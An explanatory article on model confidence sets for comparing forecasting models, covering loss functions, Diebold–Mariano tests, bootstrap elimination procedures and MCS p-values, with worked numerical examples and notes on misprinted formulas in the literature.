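# Model confidence sets for comparing forecasts, and how to read averaged relative losses

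## Forecast losses, reference models and what counts as best

A model confidence set (MCS) is the group of forecasting models left after a sequence of statistical tests has removed those that are significantly worse than the rest. The researcher picks a confidence level in advance, often 90%, and in large samples the set contains the best model or models with at least that probability. *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) gave the method its standard form, and researchers now use it on forecasts of inflation, stock-market volatility, electricity demand and air pollution. Papers in these fields usually also include a table of each model's average error divided by that of a familiar model. The set and the table are both calculated from a score for every forecast in every period.

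### Scoring a forecast

Suppose three models, A, B and C, forecast a city's electricity demand one day ahead for five days. Model A is the one the utility has used for years.

| Day | Outcome | Forecast A | Forecast B | Forecast C | Absolute error A | Absolute error B | Absolute error C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 23 | 21 | 22 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 22 | 20 | 21 | 19 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
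| 3 | 21 | 24 | 21 | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 30 | 25 | 23 | 27 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 23 | 21 | 24 | 21 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A loss is a number that scores one forecast against one outcome, and lower is better. The absolute error is the distance between the two. The squared error is that distance multiplied by itself, which gives large misses much more weight. On day 4 demand jumped to 30 and B's forecast was 23, so the absolute error was 7 and the squared error was 49. Averaging each loss over the five days gives the mean absolute error (MAE) and the mean squared error (MSE).

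| Model | MAE | MSE | MAE relative to A | MSE relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 10.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 2.0 | 10.4 | 0.67 | 1.02 |
| C | 2.4 | 6.0 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The last two columns show relative losses, which are a model's MAE or MSE divided by that of a reference model, here A, over the same days. A ratio below 1 means the model beat the reference. Ratios are popular because the raw averages depend on the units and size of the series. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) note in their tutorial *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that an MAE of 10 is presumably quite good for a series that averages 1,000 and very bad for one that averages 1.

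The meaning of a ratio depends on the reference model in its denominator, though. Economists argued for years over whether the Phillips curve, which forecasts inflation from unemployment, beats a naive forecast of no change. Stock and Watson concluded in 1999 that it does, and Atkeson and Ohanian concluded in 2001 that nobody had produced a version that does. Hansen and colleagues traced the dispute to the reference model. Stock and Watson's no-change forecast was last month's inflation rate, while Atkeson and Ohanian's was the rate over the past year. For US consumer prices from 1984 to 1996, the root mean squared error (the square root of the MSE) was 1.388 for the Phillips curve, 2.140 for the monthly no-change forecast and 1.207 for the yearly one. The Phillips curve's error ratio is therefore 0.65 relative to the monthly forecast and 1.15 relative to the yearly one.

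The other way to compare two models is to subtract their losses. The loss difference d_ij,t is the loss of model i minus the loss of model j in period t. For B against C under squared error, the five daily differences are −3, −8, −4, +40 and −3. Their mean is 4.4, which equals B's MSE minus C's, so a positive mean shows that B has the higher average loss.

Models that use the same data tend to have large losses on the same days, so pairing their losses by day cancels much of the noise. The variance of the loss difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, so a modest gap between two similar models can be easier to detect than a larger gap between two unrelated ones.

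### Best under which loss?

In the MCS literature, "best" means lowest expected loss. Expected loss is the average loss a model would have over an unlimited number of periods like those in the sample, and no one observes it. Hansen and colleagues start with a set, M0, of all the models being compared. They write μ_ij for the expected value of the loss difference d_ij,t, and assume that it is finite and the same in every period. The set of superior models, M*, contains every candidate i for which μ_ij ≤ 0 against every other candidate j, meaning that no other model in M0 has a lower expected loss.

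If two or more models tie for best, M* contains all of them. M* is defined relative to the models included in the comparison, and none of them has to describe the world correctly or even be good, so a comparison of five poor models still has at least one best model. The method also applies to candidates that are not strictly models, such as trading rules or medical treatments.

The definition also depends on the loss function. In the small table, B has the lowest MAE and C has the lowest MSE. Such disagreement can persist in any amount of data, not only in a five-day sample. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulates a highly volatile asset value for 100,000 days and scores three forecasters on it. The "statistician" knows the process that generates the data and always forecasts the true conditional mean. The "pessimist" forecasts 0.05 every day, and the "optimist"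 forecasts 5.

| Forecaster | MSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 |

The pessimist has a lower mean absolute error (MAE) than the statistician, who knows the process fully but forecasts its mean. Forecasting the mean minimizes expected squared error, while forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error. The simulated values are heavily skewed, with many small ones and a few huge ones, so the median is only 0.455 times the mean. When Gneiting let a forecaster with the same knowledge report the median instead, the MAE fell to 0.86, well below the pessimist's.

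A claim that one model is best is incomplete until it names the loss, which the researcher should choose before looking at results. The loss each model was trained to minimise also matters. Hewamalage and colleagues criticise studies in which researchers train only their own model to minimise absolute error, train all the rivals on squared error, and then compare every model by MAE.

### The lowest average in the sample

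Model C has by far the lowest MSE in the example, but only because of day 4. Without that day, the MSEs are 6.5 for A, 0.75 for B and 5.25 for C, so B's MSE is one seventh of C's. Five days is a very short test, but the same problem occurs in much longer tests when the loss depends on rare events.

Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts*, simulated forecasts of Value-at-Risk, the threshold that an investment's return should fall below on only, say, 1% of days. The average loss difference between two models often had the opposite sign to its expected value, so the worse model ranked first. Only a tiny fraction of days help show which model is better, and up to two years of daily data may contain too few of them.

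The usual tool for judging a difference between two models comes from Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano, who proposed it in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (1995). Their null hypothesis is that the expected loss difference is zero. The test statistic is the mean loss difference divided by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / √(V/n)

Here d̄ is the mean of the n loss differences and V is an estimate of their long-run variance, which allows for dependence over time. If the statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the researcher rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level. The loss need not be squared error or even symmetric, and the forecast errors can be non-normal and correlated over time.

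For B against C, the mean difference is 4.4 and the ordinary variance of the five differences is about 320, which gives a standard error of about 8.0 and a statistic of 0.55, well below the critical value of 1.96. For samples this short, researchers often add the Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold correction, which *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) applies to forecasts of Canadian unemployment and inflation. Here it would reduce the statistic to 0.49 and raise the critical value to 2.78. Although C's MSE is 42% lower than B's, these data don't justify saying that C is the better model.

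The adjustment for time is needed because forecasts made several periods ahead overlap. Two successive twelve-month forecasts share eleven months of surprises, so their errors, and usually their loss differences, are similar, and twenty such differences carry less information than twenty independent ones. The textbook variance estimate for forecasts h periods ahead therefore adds to the ordinary variance twice the sum of the first h − 1 autocovariances, which measure how strongly the differences move with their own past values. In theory, one-step forecasts need no extra terms. If the correlation between neighbouring differences is 0.5 and halves with each further step back, the long-run variance is three times the ordinary one, and the adjustment reduces a statistic of 2.5 to 1.44. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) describes positive correlation of this kind as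 typical of macroeconomic studies.

The adjustment has limits. Coroneo and Iacone (2025), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, showed that the test loses power as the dependence grows, and that past a certain point it has no power and rejects true null hypotheses. Naive reference models often cause this problem, because their errors can drift in one direction for long periods. The paper compared a simple autoregressive forecast of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2%, the inflation target. The constant was less accurate at short horizons, yet the test did not reject equal accuracy. A good model's advantage can thus be harder to establish statistically over a bad rival than over a nearly equal one.

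### From two models to a hundred

With m models there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so three models make 3 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. *Online Conditional Vine Copulas* (2026), a study of electricity demand, compares nine models, which make 36 pairs. The count multiplies when a study covers many locations. The European part of *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (2026), which concerns daily forecasts of particulate air pollution, involved 8,925 Diebold–Mariano tests. The study had to condense them into one decision per monitoring station while controlling for the number of tests.

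A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in twenty when the two models are equally good. If all 100 models had the same expected loss, about 248 of the 4,950 pairwise tests would still be significant on average. Corradi and Distaso (2010), in *Multiple forecast model evaluation*, calculate that 40 independent tests have a 0.87 chance (1 − 0.95^40) of at least one false alarm. Pairwise tests among the same models are not independent, so that exact figure does not apply to them, but the chance of a false alarm still rises with the number of tests. Corradi and Distaso call a model that looks superior only by chance "lucky". Someone who searches a large grid of p-values for the best model is quite likely to pick a lucky one.

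The classical remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 40 tests, each must be significant at the 0.00125 level, which Corradi and Distaso call very conservative. With 4,950 tests, the level is about one in 100,000, and the threshold for the statistic rises from 1.96 to about 4.4. Few real differences between forecasting models are that clear, so the correction mostly replaces false alarms with missed differences.

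Even valid p-values for every pair of models would not settle which models are best. If A is significantly better than C but B differs significantly from neither, the pairwise results do not determine whether B belongs with the best. Another family of methods, starting with Halbert White's "reality check" of 2000, tests whether any of many models beats one reference model while controlling the overall error rate. These methods suit a researcher with an obvious reference model. Adding poor models to the comparison reduces the power of White's test, and enough of them can keep it from detecting a good one.

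Hansen and colleagues wanted a procedure that didn't need a reference model. At each step it tests all the remaining models for equality at once and, if the test rejects, drops the one with the worst record. The aim is to produce a set of models, much as a confidence interval gives a range of values. The set should shrink to one or a few models when the data carry a lot of information about which forecasts are better, and stay large, possibly as large as M0, when they carry little. With five days of electricity demand, a set that kept all three models would be a reasonable answer. Picking the model with the lowest MSE always produces a single winner and doesn't show how easily another sample could have produced a different one.

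### Differences and ratios

The standard MCS works on loss differences, but the tables reported with it mostly show loss ratios. *The "Rough" HAR Model* (2026) is a typical example. Its reference is the HAR model, a regression that forecasts volatility from past averages over a day, a week and a month. The tables give each rival's loss as a ratio to HAR's for ten exchange-traded funds, and stars mark the models in the 75%, 90% or 95% confidence set. The last row averages the ratios over the ten funds and has no stars, because the MCS was run on each fund separately.

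The loss ratios and the stars do not always match. On SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, the best model's loss is 0.86 of HAR's, and HAR is in none of the three sets. On XLE, a fund of energy companies, the gap is much wider, with a ratio of 0.69, yet HAR stays in even the 75% set, the strictest of the three. Two-model tests show the same mismatch. In *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), a variant of HAR has a daily loss ratio of 1.181 to the study's reference model, which reads as 18% worse, but the Diebold–Mariano test finds it significantly worse on only 11 of the 50 assets.

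## How the procedure eliminates models, step by step

The stars in those tables come from an equivalence test and an elimination rule. The test checks whether the remaining models have equal expected loss, and the rule picks the model to drop if the test rejects. Neither uses loss ratios, so the ratios and the stars may not agree.

### The loop

Hansen and colleagues define the procedure for a significance level α, such as 10%:

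1. Start with M equal to M0, the full set of candidates.
2. Test, at level α, the null hypothesis that all models in M have the same expected loss (μ_ij = 0 for every pair i and j in M).
3. If the test does not reject, stop. The models now in M are the model confidence set at level 1 − α.
4. If the test rejects, remove the model that the elimination rule picks and go back to step 2.

Each round removes one model, so ten candidates need at most nine tests. The last remaining model has nothing to be compared with, so it cannot be removed and the set is never empty.

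Every round uses the same α. False rejections do not accumulate across rounds, because the loop stops at the first test that does not reject, and Hansen and colleagues prove that the 1 − α guarantee still holds in large samples. A higher confidence level never gives a smaller set. For example, any test that rejects at 10% also rejects at 25%, so the loop eliminates at least as many models for the 75% set as for the 90% set.

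Johansen's trace test uses a similar sequence of hypotheses to count the long-run relationships among several time series. Those hypotheses have a natural order: no relationship, at most one, at most two, and so on. Forecasting models have no such order, so the elimination rule has to use the data to decide which model to remove next.

### Two statistics and their elimination rules

The equivalence test needs one number that summarises how unequal the models' losses are. Write L̄_i for the mean loss of model i over the n periods and L̄· for the average of these means across the m models in M. There are two natural differences to look at:

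d̄_ij = L̄_i − L̄_j (model i against model j)

d̄_i· = L̄_i − L̄· (model i against the average of the remaining models)

Dividing each by its standard error gives a t-statistic:

t_ij = d̄_ij / se(d̄_ij)

t_i· = d̄_i· / se(d̄_i·)

The first of these is the Diebold–Mariano statistic. The two usual test statistics take the largest value over all pairs or over all models.

| Statistic | Formula | Model to drop after a rejection |
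|---|---|---|
| T_max | the largest t_i· over all i in M | the model with the largest t_i· |
| T_R | the largest absolute value of t_ij over all pairs in M | the worse model of the pair with the largest t_ij |

Both statistics test the same null hypothesis, because the expected losses are all equal exactly when each equals their average. When only two models are left, each model's excess over the average loss is half the difference between the two models' losses, and its standard error is half that of the difference, so T_max and T_R both equal the absolute value of the Diebold–Mariano statistic.

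T_max has no absolute value because only a positive t_i· is evidence that a model is worse than the rest. In T_R the absolute value makes no difference, because swapping i and j only changes the sign of t_ij, so the largest value over all ordered pairs equals the largest absolute value.

Since both rules use standardised differences, the model with the highest average loss is not always eliminated first. In the *Appendix* to their paper, Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2010) compare 19 forecasts of US consumer price inflation for 1970 to 1983. A forecast based on payroll employment growth had a root mean squared error of 2.408, slightly above the 2.379 of a forecast based on the change in capacity utilisation. Yet with a bootstrap that used six-month blocks, the payroll forecast was in the 75% set, while the capacity forecast just missed the 90% set. The capacity forecast's disadvantage was smaller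 on average but varied less, which made it easier to distinguish from noise.

The older way to test several equalities at once is a quadratic-form statistic, which combines all the mean differences into one sum of squares and has a standard chi-squared distribution. Hansen and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on it. It needs an estimate of the full covariance matrix, which for 100 models has 4,950 distinct covariances, too many to estimate reliably from a few hundred periods of data. It can also reject because many small differences add up, even when no single model is clearly inferior. When T_max rejects, by contrast, the procedure removes the model whose t-statistic produced the rejection. Hansen and colleagues call this match between the test and the elimination rule coherency, and they use it to limit the chance of dropping a best model in samples of ordinary size.

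Printed versions of these formulas vary, and some of the differences can change which model is eliminated. Bernardi and Catania (2014), in *The Model Confidence Set package for R*, divide the sum of a model's differences by m − 1 instead of m. This scales the excess and its standard error by the same factor, so t_i· is unchanged. However, their printed elimination rule for T_max divides the excess by its variance instead of its standard error. If one model has an excess of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.05 and another has an excess of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.02, the t-statistics are 6 and 5, so the first model should be eliminated. Dividing by the variances gives 120 and 250, which would eliminate the second model instead.

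### An example with three models

Suppose models 1, 2 and 3 have mean losses of 1.00, 1.05 and 1.40, so the average is 1.15. The table shows both rounds of the procedure with T_max, taking the standard errors as given for now.

| Round | Model | Mean loss | Excess over average | Standard error | t_i· |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | −0.15 | 0.045 | −3.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.05 | −0.10 | 0.045 | −2.2 |
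| 1 | 3 | 1.40 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | −0.025 | 0.02 | −1.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.05 | 0.025 | 0.02 | 1.25 |

In round 1, T_max is about 3.1. A single normal variable exceeds that value with probability about 0.0009. Any of the three models could produce such a value, so the p-value is about three times as large, or 0.003. The test rejects the null hypothesis at any usual significance level, and the procedure eliminates model 3.

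The two remaining models have an average loss of 1.025. Model 2 was better than average in round 1 and is worse than average in round 2, although its loss has not changed. The standard errors have more than halved because model 3's variable losses no longer enter the average. T_max is now 1.25. Since the two t-statistics are equal in size and opposite in sign, the p-value is the chance that a standard normal variable falls outside ±1.25, about 0.21.

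At α = 0.10 the test does not reject, so the procedure stops and the 90% set is {1, 2}. At α = 0.25 the test rejects, so the procedure also removes model 2 and the 75% set is {1}.

T_R leads to the same sets here. The standard errors in the table imply that the difference between model 3 and either rival has a standard error of about 0.12. Model 3 is 3.3 standard errors worse than model 1 and 2.9 worse than model 2, while model 2 is about 1.2 worse than model 1. T_R is the largest of these, 3.3, and the rule drops model 3.

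*Large-scale model comparison with fast model confidence sets* (Barde, 2025) prints the formula for T_max with an absolute value, and the example also shows why this is a problem. The statistic in round 1 would be 3.3 instead of 3.1, and it would come from model 1, the best of the three. The elimination rule would still drop model 3, even though the evidence for rejecting came from model 1.

### The bootstrap

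The 0.003 in round 1 came from a rough normal calculation. That shortcut fails with more models because the distribution of the largest t-statistic depends on how strongly the models' losses move together. Under the null hypothesis, the largest of ten t-statistics would exceed 1.645 about 40% of the time if they were independent, but only about 5% of the time if they were nearly identical. Real forecasting models fall between these two cases.

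Hansen and colleagues therefore estimate the distribution by resampling the observed losses. The steps for T_max, in order, are:

1. Choose a block length l, long enough to keep the dependence over time, and a number of resamples B.
2. Draw the indexes. For each resample, pick a random period as a starting point and take l consecutive periods from there. Pick another starting point, take another l periods, and continue until there are n periods, cutting off any surplus. A block that runs past the last period continues from period 1. Save all B lists of periods.
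3. Compute each model's mean loss L̄_i in the actual sample and its mean loss L̄\*_b,i over the periods in each resample b. Store L̄_i and the deviation ζ\*_b,i = L̄\*_b,i − L̄_i.
4. For the models now in M, subtract the average deviation in each resample, ζ\*_b,·, from each model's own deviation. The mean of the squared results over all B resamples is the estimated variance of d̄_i·, and its square root is the standard error.
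5. Compute t_i· for each model, and T_max.
6. In each resample, divide ζ\*_b,i − ζ\*_b,· by the standard error from step 4 and take the largest value across models. Call it T\*_b. The B values of T\*_b form the estimated null distribution.
7. The p-value is the share of resamples in which T\*_b is at least as large as T_max.
8. If the p-value is below α, drop the model with the largest t_i· and return to step 4.

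The formula for step 7 in the *Appendix* has its inequality reversed. As printed, it counts the resamples in which T_max exceeds its resampled value, so the strongest evidence against equal accuracy would give a p-value near 1. The 2011 article prints the inequality correctly where it applies the same idea to regression models.

For T_R, steps 4 to 6 use pairs of models, and the other steps stay the same. The deviation for a pair is ζ\*_b,i − ζ\*_b,j. Its mean square over the resamples estimates the variance of d̄_ij, and T\*_b is the largest absolute standardised deviation over all pairs.

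Steps 1 to 3 happen once, and steps 4 to 8 repeat. Because every round uses the same indexes, a change in the p-value between rounds comes from removing a model rather than from new random draws. This also saves computation, since later rounds need only the stored means and deviations. The arch package, a Python package for volatility models and bootstrap methods, also draws its indexes once and reuses them.

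Each resample draws whole periods, with the losses of all the models in them. If two models both had large losses in some week, they both have large losses whenever that week is drawn. The resamples therefore preserve the correlation between the models' losses, so the procedure doesn't need to estimate a covariance matrix.

#### The bootstrap on five days of data

The electricity example from the previous section is small enough to check by hand. Five days is far too short a sample for the bootstrap to be reliable, but the arithmetic is the same as for five thousand. The squared errors were:

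| Day | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 25 | 49 | 9 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Mean | 10.2 | 10.4 | 6.0 |

With blocks of two days, a resample needs three starting days, and the second day of the third block is dropped. There are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 equally likely resamples, few enough to use all of them instead of drawing at random. Over the 125, the standard errors of the excess losses are 0.89 for A, 4.02 for B and 3.35 for C.

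| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess over the average | 1.33 | 1.53 | −2.87 |
| Standard error | 0.89 | 4.02 | 3.35 |
| t_i· | 1.50 | 0.38 | −0.86 |

T_max is 1.50 and comes from A, although B has the higher MSE. B's excess is due entirely to day 4, so it varies widely between resamples, and its standard error is more than four times A's.

The null distribution comes from 125 resamples, which contain the day of the demand jump different numbers of times. For example, starting days 4, 3 and 4 give the days 4, 5, 3, 4, 4, so the demand jump on day 4 appears three times. Starting days 5, 1 and 2 give 5, 1, 1, 2, 2, where the first block wraps around from the last day to the first, and the demand jump does not appear.

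| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Days 4, 5, 3, 4, 4** | | | |
| Mean loss | 17.6 | 29.6 | 7.0 |
| Deviation from the actual mean | 7.4 | 19.2 | 1.0 |
| Less the average deviation (9.2) | −1.8 | 10.0 | −8.2 |
| Divided by the standard error | −2.03 | 2.49 | −2.45 |
| **Days 5, 1, 1, 2, 2** | | | |
| Mean loss | 6.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Deviation from the actual mean | −4.2 | −9.4 | 0.0 |
| Less the average deviation (−4.53) | 0.33 | −4.87 | 4.53 |
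| Divided by the standard error | 0.38 | −1.21 | 1.35 |

T\*_b is 2.49 in the first resample and 1.35 in the second, so only the first reaches the observed value of 1.50 and counts towards the p-value. Of the 125 resamples, 18 have a T\*_b of at least 1.50 (two tie it exactly), which gives a p-value of 18/125, or 0.144. At the 90% level the test does not reject, and the set keeps all three models. At the 75% level the test rejects, and the procedure removes A. The test of B against C then has a p-value of 68/125, or 0.544, so the procedure stops at {B, C}. B stays in the set despite having the worst MSE of the three, because five days are too few to tell whether its miss on day 4 was typical.

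### Why the bootstrap recentres the losses

A p-value is the chance of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The observed sample usually does not match the null hypothesis. In the three-model example, model 3's mean loss was 0.25 above the average, so resamples of those data would give estimates that vary around 0.25, while the test requires the variation around zero.

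Subtracting L̄_i in step 3 fixes this. With blocks that wrap around, every period is equally likely to be drawn, so a model's resampled mean loss equals its actual mean on average. Its deviation ζ\*_b,i therefore averages zero, whether the model is good or bad. All models then have the same expected loss in the recentred resamples, as the null hypothesis requires, while the variances and the correlations between models stay as they were in the data. Hansen and colleagues impose the null in their theory by subtracting the unknown μ_ij from every loss difference, and the bootstrap does the same with the sample mean in place of μ_ij.

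Without recentring, the test would almost never reject. Model 3's resampled t-statistics would scatter around 3.1, its observed value, so about half of them would be at least that large, and the p-value would be about 0.5 instead of 0.003. The p-value would stay near 0.5 even if Model 3 were worse, with a mean loss of 2.40, because the resampled statistics would rise with the observed one.

Hall and Wilson (1991), in *Two Guidelines for Bootstrap Hypothesis Testing*, give an example from outside forecasting. Twenty temperature readings have a mean of 454.6 degrees and a standard error of about 4. The null hypothesis is a true mean of 440, so the gap is 14.6 degrees, more than three and a half standard errors. When they resampled without recentring, a gap had to exceed 21.0 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test did not reject. With recentring, the threshold was 7.4 and the test rejected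 easily. They add that the fault gets worse the further the null hypothesis is from the truth, with the power of the uncentred test falling to the significance level or below.

Hall and Wilson's second guideline is to recompute the standard error within each resample, which brings the test's actual error rate closer to the nominal one. The MCS bootstrap instead uses the standard error from step 4 for every resample. They expect the guideline to matter mainly when a result is borderline. An MCS p-value of 0.099 or 0.101 is borderline for the 90% set, so whether a model with such a p-value makes the set is weak evidence about the model.

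### MCS p-values

To avoid repeating the loop for each confidence level, most software eliminates models one by one until a single model is left, regardless of α, and records the test's p-value in each round. It then uses these p-values to compute a number for each model that shows which confidence sets the model belongs to.

The p-value of the round in which a model goes is not quite the right number. Hansen and colleagues illustrate this with a constructed example, here with their results for the first eight models to go and the last one left:

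| Order of elimination | p-value of the test | MCS p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2nd | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3rd | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 4th | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 5th | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 6th | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 7th | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 8th | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| … | … | … |
| Last | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At α = 0.03, the third model stays in the set even though its own round has a p-value of 0.02. The first test has a p-value of 0.01 and rejects, but the second has a p-value of 0.04 and does not, so the procedure stops before the third round. It eliminates the third model only if all of the first three tests reject, which requires α above 0.04.

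A model's MCS p-value is therefore the largest test p-value up to and including the round that eliminates it. Hansen and colleagues prove that a model belongs to the (1 − α) set exactly when its MCS p-value is at least α. In the table, the set at α = 0.05 excludes the first four models, and the set at α = 0.10 excludes the first six. In the three-model example, the MCS p-values are 0.003 for model 3, 0.21 for model 2 and 1.00 for model 1, so the sets at both levels contain models 1 and 2.

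Published tables use the p-values in the same way. *Realized Tail-Risk Conditional Autoregressive Expectile Models* (2026), a study of forecasts of large financial losses, runs the procedure with T_R and 5,000 resamples. It keeps a model in the 90% set if its p-value is at least 0.10 and in the 75% set if it is at least 0.25. Barde's printed rule instead keeps models whose p-value is below 1 − α. In the three-model example at α = 0.10, that rule would keep models 2 and 3 and eliminate model 1, so it is presumably a mistake.

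Because MCS p-values are running maxima, they often tie. *Multiple Comparisons*, a tutorial for the Python package arch, compares 25 models on simulated data. Twelve have a p-value of 0.000 because none of the 1,000 resamples reached the observed statistic in any round up to the one that eliminated them. Four models share 0.003 and another four share 0.350. Tied models enter and leave the set together as the confidence level changes, but they are not necessarily equally accurate.

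The p-values also don't rank the models by true quality. In the tutorial's design, models with higher numbers use less noisy data, so their forecasts should tend to be better. Yet model 440 has a p-value of 0.003 and drops out of the 90% set, while the noisier model 260 stays in with 0.141. The procedure is designed only to keep the best model, number 480, which it did here.

Continuing the eliminations until one model remains takes little computation in most studies, but not in very large ones. In Barde's review of the 200 most cited papers that use the method, the median study compares 11 models. With T_R, each round searches a table of all remaining pairs in every resample, so the running time grows with the cube of the number of models. Barde had to stop testing the standard algorithm at 928 models, when it needed 20.1 gigabytes of memory.

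Barde's alternative starts with two models and adds the others one at a time, so its running time grows with the square of the number of models rather than the cube. It works with T_R because a new model only has to be compared with each existing one. With T_max, the average that a new model should be compared with depends on the model's place in the elimination order, which isn't known yet. In 6,400 simulated datasets, a version that goes through the models twice always produced a set of the same size as the standard algorithm. Barde then applied the approach to 4,800 models of stock volatility.

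### What a p-value of 1.00 means

The last model left always has an MCS p-value of 1.00. Hansen and colleagues set this value by convention, because the null hypothesis would be that the model is as good as itself, which cannot be false. The p-value therefore does not measure how good the model is or how much better it performed than the others.

Both elimination rules drop only a model whose mean loss is above that of some other remaining model. The model with the lowest mean loss in the sample is therefore never eliminated, and unless two models tie, it is always the last one left, with a p-value of 1.00. In the five-day example that model is C, and its p-value of 1.00 means only that it has the lowest MSE.

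In the three-model example, model 2's p-value of 0.21 means that if models 1 and 2 had the same expected loss, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur in about 21% of samples. It does not measure how likely model 2 is to be the better of the two. The p-values also cannot be the probabilities that each model is the best, because the three values, 0.003, 0.21 and 1.00, add up to more than 1.

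The same mistake is common with ordinary p-values. The arch tutorial describes the p-values of a related test as "the probability that the null is true given the realizations", but no p-value is that probability. In the MCS, the 90% describes how the procedure performs over many samples, while any one set either contains all the best models or doesn't. A Bayesian analysis can give each model a probability of being best, and those probabilities add up to 1. It requires priors for every model and its parameters, and Hansen and colleagues consider it an advantage of the MCS that it doesn't need them.

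## What the surviving set guarantees, and how it performs in simulations

The 90% level of a model confidence set (MCS) is a large-sample guarantee. Hansen and colleagues prove that, in the limit as the number of periods grows, the MCS contains every model in M\*, the candidates that share the lowest expected loss, with probability at least 1 − α. They also prove that the probability that it contains any particular inferior model goes to zero.

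The proof relies on three assumptions, which must hold for every group M of candidates:

1. If all models in M are equally good, the test rejects with a probability of at most α in large samples.
2. If they are not equally good, the probability that the test rejects goes to one.
3. If they are not equally good, the probability that the elimination rule picks a member of M\* goes to zero.

### Why the errors do not add up

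Suppose three of ten candidate models tie for best. While any of the seven inferior models remains in M, the null hypothesis of equal performance is false, so in a large sample the test rejects it and the elimination rule removes an inferior model. After seven rounds only the three best are left. The null hypothesis is now true, and the test rejects it with probability at most α. If it does not reject, the procedure stops with those three models.

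If the test does reject, one of the best models is removed and the set no longer covers M\*. Later rounds may remove another, but they take place only in samples where coverage has already failed, so they don't raise the probability of failure. In Corradi and Distaso's calculation, by contrast, all 40 independent tests take place regardless of the others' results, and each can produce its own false rejection.

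The result is stronger when there is a single best model. The procedure then never tests a true null hypothesis, because it has nothing left to test once only the best model remains. In the limit, the set consists of that model alone with probability one, whatever α the researcher chose. The theorem's 1 − α guarantee is therefore needed in the limit only when models tie for best. In samples of ordinary size, nearly tied models behave much like exactly tied ones, so the guarantee still matters when exact ties are unlikely.

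For T_max and T_R, the three assumptions hold if the loss differences have a distribution that stays the same over time, a dependence on the past that fades, and a finite moment of order slightly above two. The losses themselves can be less stable, because a recession that raises every model's loss by the same amount cancels out of the differences. A break that hurts one model more than the others does violate the conditions. Hansen and colleagues also advise caution when the forecasts depend on estimated parameters, especially if one model is a special case of another.

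### Coherency between the test and the elimination rule

In a sample of 100 or 200 periods, the second and third assumptions hold only roughly. The test may reject because of one model while the rule removes another.

The coherency between test and rule described earlier limits this problem. Hansen and colleagues state it as the condition that

P(the test rejects and the rule picks a member of M\*) ≤ P₀(the test rejects)

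where P₀ is the probability after recentring the loss differences so that all models are equally good. If the test has the right error rate under the null, the left-hand side is at most α in each round, whether or not the remaining models are equal.

T_max and its own elimination rule satisfy the condition. The rule can remove a best model only if that model has the largest t-statistic in the group and the statistic exceeds the critical value. A best model's expected loss is never above the group's average. Compared with the case where all models have equal expected loss, its t-statistic therefore tends to be lower and is less likely to exceed the critical value. The same reasoning applies to T_R.

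Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, argue that the proofs have a gap, which they thank Johanna Ziegel for pointing out. The assumptions are about fixed groups of models, but the groups the procedure tests depend on the data. Kim and Ramdas conclude that the proofs need stronger assumptions.

The gap is easy to close for the large-sample theorem when the list of candidates is fixed. Ten candidates, for example, form only 1,023 groups. For each group that contains M\* and at least one inferior model, the chance of removing a best model goes to zero. The sum of these chances therefore also goes to zero, so it doesn't matter which groups the data select. This argument fails if, as the sample grows, the number of candidates also grows or the differences between models shrink. It also fails for the finite-sample version of the theorem,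 where the chance for each group can be as high as α and the sum can exceed α. Evidence on coverage in ordinary samples therefore has to come mostly from simulations.

### The 2011 simulations

Hansen and colleagues simulated the losses of 10, 40 or 100 models over 250 periods, repeating each design 2,500 times. They computed 90% sets with 1,000 bootstrap resamples and blocks of two periods. Each model's loss has a standard deviation of 1 in every period, and expected losses rise in equal steps from the best model to the worst. The spread, or the difference in expected loss between the best and worst models, is zero in some designs and ranges from 0.32 to 2.53 in the others.

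The published figures need correcting because of a programming error, which Hansen, Nason and Lunde (2014) report in *Corrigendum to "The Model Confidence Set"*. The simulations used the smallest t_i· instead of the largest, together with the elimination rule for T_max. The smallest t_i· belongs to the model that did best against the average, so the test could reject because one model was unusually good. The rule would then remove a different model, possibly a best one that had been unlucky. This combination is coherent only in special cases, and Hansen, Nason and Lunde advise against using it. The original paper's inflation comparisons have the same error, so readers should treat their p-values with caution too.

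With that reservation, these are some of the results for losses of constant variance:

| Candidates | Spread | Correlation between losses | Share of sets that contain M\* | Average number of models kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.885 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.990 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.53 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.1 |
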